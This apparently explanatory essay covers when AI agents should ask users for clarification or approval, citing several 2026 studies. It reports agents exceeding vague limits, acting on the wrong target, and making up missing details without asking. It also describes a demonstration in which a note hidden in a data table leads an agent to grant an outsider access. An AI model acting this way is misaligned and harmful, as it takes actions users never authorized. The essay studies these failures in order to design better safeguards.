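When Maya writes "looks good", the system can let the agent pay the $200 deposit, block the payment, or ask her what she meant. Asking is less safe than it seems, because it works only if the system notices that something is unclear, asks a question that settles it, and gets an answer that Maya has thought about. Agents often miss the ambiguity or ask a question that doesn't resolve it, and people often answer without thinking.

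### What can be unclear

A conversation can leave open the goal, the object, the limits or the scope of an approval, and each calls for a different question:

| What is unclear | Maya's dinner | A question that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | She may want a booking or only a shortlist | Should I book a table or just send you options? |
| Object | She has two cards | Which card should I use for the deposit? |
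| Limits | Her $900 may or may not include drinks | Does the $900 have to cover drinks? |
| Scope of an approval | She approves a deposit, and then the restaurant cancels | May I pay a deposit somewhere else? |

The scope of a refusal can also be unclear. If Maya refuses to pay a restaurant's deposit, she may dislike that restaurant or object to deposits in general. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends letting users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. It also notes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, not preference, so ten approvals in a row aren't good evidence that the user wants to allow an eleventh action.

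Users often give broader approvals than they need. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules cover every Python command, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. Someone who only wanted to stop approving the same script repeatedly may have allowed far more. Claude Code's auto mode does not apply these broad rules.

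### Do agents notice what is missing?

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took 48 tasks and made the goal, the context or the limits of each one vague, or left them out entirely. "Context" here includes the object, such as which file to use. They tested five models in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. These are some of the results:

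| What the agent received | Completed the task | Stayed within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| No clear goal | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Vague limits | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| No stated limits | 77.5% | 4.7% |

An agent that doesn't know the goal usually can't finish, so the user finds out that something was missing. Not knowing the limits doesn't make an agent finish less often, so the user may never learn that it crossed one. The last row is a slightly unfair test, since an agent can't follow a limit that nobody has stated. Vague limits are a better test, and agents still broke them in more than half of the runs.

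When information was vague or missing, agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the four harnesses and 26.6% in the other. They rarely asked about limits. The researchers didn't answer these questions, but they estimated the effect of full answers by substituting results from runs with complete instructions. With full answers, agents would have completed tasks with no clear goal 38.0% of the time, up from 13.8%, but would have complied with unstated limits only 9.4% of the time, up from 4.7%.

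A different problem arises when it is unclear which object the user means, because agents tend to pick one. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of each of 69 system maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. The versions varied in how clearly the user described the action and how precisely they identified the target, and in how far a mistake would spread. The agents ran without permission prompts. When the user named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted did what the user wanted and nothing more. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", only 8.6% of these runs did, and the agent changed a wrong object in 75.1%.

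Agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and harness. They asked more often as the target became vaguer, but higher stakes made little difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it would affect shared or live systems. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent with several possible targets has an obvious question to ask, whereas a dangerous command isn't missing any specific information. If so, a permission check should trigger a question based on possible harm instead of relying on the agent to ask.

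The harness also affects how often a model asks. The same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Most of the models in this study were small, so stronger ones may do better, although *AM-Bench* tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol and still found low rates of asking.

### Do the questions help?

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from tasks in three benchmarks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. Gemini 3 Flash never used it on programming tasks, while GPT-5.2 used it in 97% of runs on a benchmark of tool use. On that benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the original tasks, but only 47% of the incomplete ones when it couldn't ask questions and 78% when it could. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. GPT-5.2 improved about as much, from 42% to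 74%, but asked more questions.

Vague wording can be worse than a missing detail. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase like "the file", agents often confidently assumed the wrong thing, whereas removing the detail could make the gap easier to notice.

Agents also ask fewer questions when told the user is busy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. The benefit of asking fell from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points on a measure of partial progress. The busy-executive instructions allowed the agent to interrupt only if going ahead would cause "a factual failure". Paying an unauthorized deposit might not count as one, so a system that reduces interruptions should make an exception for questions about permission.

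An agent can complete some tasks only if it asks the user the right question. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks set in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify. In each, the agent has to request a missing detail, report that something is impossible, get approval, or do several of these. For example, a user asks the agent to order what their brother wants, but the money the brother sent doesn't match the total price. The brother forgot to mention an item, so the agent should raise the mismatch before placing the order.

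The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of these tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8%, but on 78.1% when it had all the user's answers from the start, which suggests that getting those answers was much of the difficulty. On failed tasks, agents asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions, and fewer than half of the questions they did ask were necessary.

Chen and colleagues found that some agents never noticed that information was missing. Others noticed but made it up, or asked so vaguely that the user couldn't help. Some asked several questions at once and then matched the answers to the wrong ones. If Maya's agent asks whether she likes the restaurant and whether to pay the deposit, and she answers "yes", the agent still can't tell whether she approved the deposit. An agent should therefore ask for permission separately from other questions.

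Telling a model to ask when in doubt isn't enough. In experiments by Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, models with such instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The researchers' remedy is to train the model with two separate rewards. One depends on whether the request was really ambiguous, and the other on how much the user's reply helped:

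value of a question = log P(a | x, r) − log P(a | x)

Here a is the correct answer, x is the conversation before the reply, and r is the reply. If the reply doesn't make the correct answer more likely, the question didn't help. For permission, the correct answer would be whether the user allows the action, so training would need examples in which that is known.

### When is asking worth the cost?

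Even a good question interrupts the user. A simple rule is to compare the expected costs of permitting, blocking and asking. Let p be the probability that the user authorized the action, H the harm if the user did not, B the loss from a wrongful block, and q the cost of asking. Let m be the chance that the user, when asked, approves an unauthorized action by mistake. Then:

- permitting costs (1 − p)H
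- blocking costs pB
- asking costs q + (1 − p)mH

The system should permit the action, block it or ask the user, whichever has the lowest expected loss. Suppose it is 95% sure that an action is authorized, and that the loss is H = 50 for permitting an unauthorized action, B = 1 for blocking an authorized one and q = 0.1 for asking. The expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 for permitting and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for blocking. If the user never approves anything by mistake, the expected loss for asking is only 0.1, so the system should ask even though the action is probably authorized.

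How sure must the system be to skip the question? Permitting is cheaper than asking only if

(1 − p)(1 − m)H < q

If the user is perfectly attentive and the possible harm, H, is 50, p has to be above 99.8%. If H is only 1, as it might be for a draft the user can delete, 90% is enough, so no single confidence threshold can suit both cases.

The system by Fleming and colleagues sets separate thresholds for risk and uncertainty, in their example 8.0 out of 10 and 0.6. A task with a risk of 7.9 and an uncertainty of 0.59 would go ahead automatically, while one with a risk of 8.1 and an uncertainty of 0.01 would need review. If uncertainty means the chance of a mistake, the first task has a much higher expected harm. Multiplying the two numbers would avoid this.

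Any such rule also depends on a good estimate of p. A system that is right only 95% of the time when it is 99.9% confident will skip questions it should ask. Fleming and colleagues suggest running the model several times and measuring how much its answers differ, but they leave calibration to future work. This method can also miss errors, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

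### How often do people approve by mistake?

The case for asking weakens quickly as m rises. The best-known estimate comes from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. That makes m = 0.864, and asking in the example then costs

0.1 + 0.05 × 0.864 × 50 ≈ 2.3

This is slightly better than permitting the action (2.5) but much worse than blocking it (0.95). With these values, asking is better than blocking only if m is below 0.34.

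The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the automatic check blocked. They also added little protection beyond the check, refusing only six of the 116 commands that it allowed. Claude Code nevertheless returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so a user who is already tired of interruptions may have to make the hardest decisions.

For ordinary users, 0.864 could be too high or too low. They may be more careful than the testers because their own files are at risk, but they could also miss an action that might exceed what they authorized more often than an obviously dangerous command.

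Yan's experiment, described earlier, gives another estimate of m for actions of doubtful scope. Participants who ruled on every action approved 40% of those outside the task. With m = 0.40, the loss from asking is 1.1, still more than the loss from blocking. But the share of mistakes was probably lower than 40%, because some of these approvals were deliberate. A participant who understands that a $25 lounge pass isn't part of the task and approves it anyway has authorized it.

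### What the prompt shows

Users can't catch a problem that the approval prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, users had approved actions after seeing a prompt that showed the command but not what it would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

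*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts help. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so the user can spot the violation only if they know where the file's contents came from.

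The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four kinds of prompt, and each volunteer ruled on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The last column of this table applies the decision rule with the same costs as before:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Median time | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 16.3 seconds | 1.48 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 23.4 seconds | 1.18 |
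| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 38.6 seconds | 0.91 |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 33.2 seconds | 0.70 |

With the last two prompts, the expected loss from asking falls below the 0.95 from blocking. But the rule doesn't account for people refusing actions they had authorized. Volunteers refused 12.5% of legitimate requests with the full log and 14.2% with the final version. If each refusal counts as a wrongful block, the loss from asking rises to 1.03 with the full log and 0.84 with the final version, so only the final version still beats blocking. Volunteers also took about twice as long to answer the longer prompts as the shortest one, but the calculation uses the same q for every prompt.

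The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. A more serious problem is that half of the requests were unsafe, which probably made the volunteers more suspicious than someone who meets an unsafe request once a month. Still, the study shows that the designer can partly control m. If Maya sees only "approve payment of $200", she has little to think about. A better prompt would also remind her that she asked the agent to book nothing without her approval, and include the fact that this payment would hold a table for twelve on Friday.

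### Could the system predict the answer?

If people have consistent preferences, a system might be able to predict their answers without asking. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues surveyed 205 people about which personal data an assistant could share with various tools. They then predicted each person's remaining answers from that person's earlier answers and those of similar people.

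The predictions were right 85.1% of the time. When a participant didn't want to share something, the system wrongly predicted permission in 15.2% of cases. When the system answered only if it was very confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left 74.1% of the decisions to the user.

These figures cover only answers of "always share" or "never share". On average, more than half of all answers were "yes" or "no" with a request to ask again next time, and the researchers left those out of the prediction test. The system was therefore tested only on cases where people had already made up their minds. Predicting whether someone wants to decide each time is a separate problem, and it may matter more for permission.

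When the system had no earlier answers from a person, it relied on details such as age, education and attitudes to privacy, and was 66.9% accurate. About 69% of the answers in the test were "always share", so predicting that every time would have scored slightly higher. Answers from one to four earlier requests raised accuracy to 77.7%. A person's age and education don't give an agent permission to do anything, whereas earlier choices are at least something the user has communicated.

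Predictions can also reproduce users' mistakes. When participants mistakenly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. A system that learns from such choices may keep sharing data that the user would have withheld if given a better explanation of what was necessary.

Prediction is most useful when little is at stake. When Wu and colleagues' system predicted that a person would share something, it was right 92.8% of the time. If we use that figure as p, the expected harm from permitting an action is about 0.07 when the possible harm is 1, which is less than the 0.1 assigned to asking. When the possible harm is 50, the expected harm rises to 3.6, and the system should ask or block. The survey covered only data sharing, so the 92.8% figure may not hold for payments or deletions.

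### Confirming the task instead of each action

Another way to ask fewer questions is to ask once about the whole task. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because a plan contains more to disagree with. If users objected to each step independently 3% of the time, they would reject about 39% of sixteen-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). They may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it goes beyond what they allowed. Repeating Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan would be a fairer comparison, but nobody has done so.

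Asking the user to confirm helps only if the answer settles something. Yan's third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, and chose "ask" for 81% of them. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the total time, including writing the rules, wasn't reliably lower. The group also blocked less overreach than people who decided on every action individually. Of the 148 actions outside the task that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked. "Spending money" may be too broad a category for a firm rule. Maya could more easily decide in advance on one deposit of up to $200 for Friday's dinner.

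*Permission isn't purpose*, by Sinha and Zaharia, describes Omnigent, an open-source agent system that confirms the purpose of a whole session with the user. The user describes the task, the agent drafts a policy from it, and the user approves the policy. The policy then allows each action, blocks it or sends it to the user. The agent can't widen the policy during the session without a person's approval.

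In Sinha and Zaharia's demonstration, an agent checks the quality of a customer table and posts a summary. An attacker has hidden a note in the table asking for access on behalf of an outside auditor. The agent grants the access without the policy, but with it the agent can only read the table, because giving anyone access isn't part of the approved purpose. The demonstration covers one attack, chosen by the people who built the defense. The policy also requires approval before the agent posts the summary, even though the user had requested it, so confirming the task doesn't remove every unnecessary question. Sinha and Zaharia acknowledge that the policy controls which actions run but not the information that passes through them.

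A signed statement adds proof of what the user confirmed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates for purchases. If the user is present, they sign for a particular cart and price. If the agent will buy something later, the user signs the conditions in advance, such as a price limit and a time. Anyone handling the payment can check that nobody has altered the record.

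A signature would protect Maya if an attacker changed the restaurant's account number after she signed for the deposit. It wouldn't help if the number was already wrong when she signed, or if she signed without reading. Conditions she signs in advance also need to be written as carefully as any other task record. If the agent turns "somewhere nice for under $900" into a mandate to pay any restaurant up to $900, her signature proves that she accepted those words, but not that she noticed they also allow a $900 deposit.
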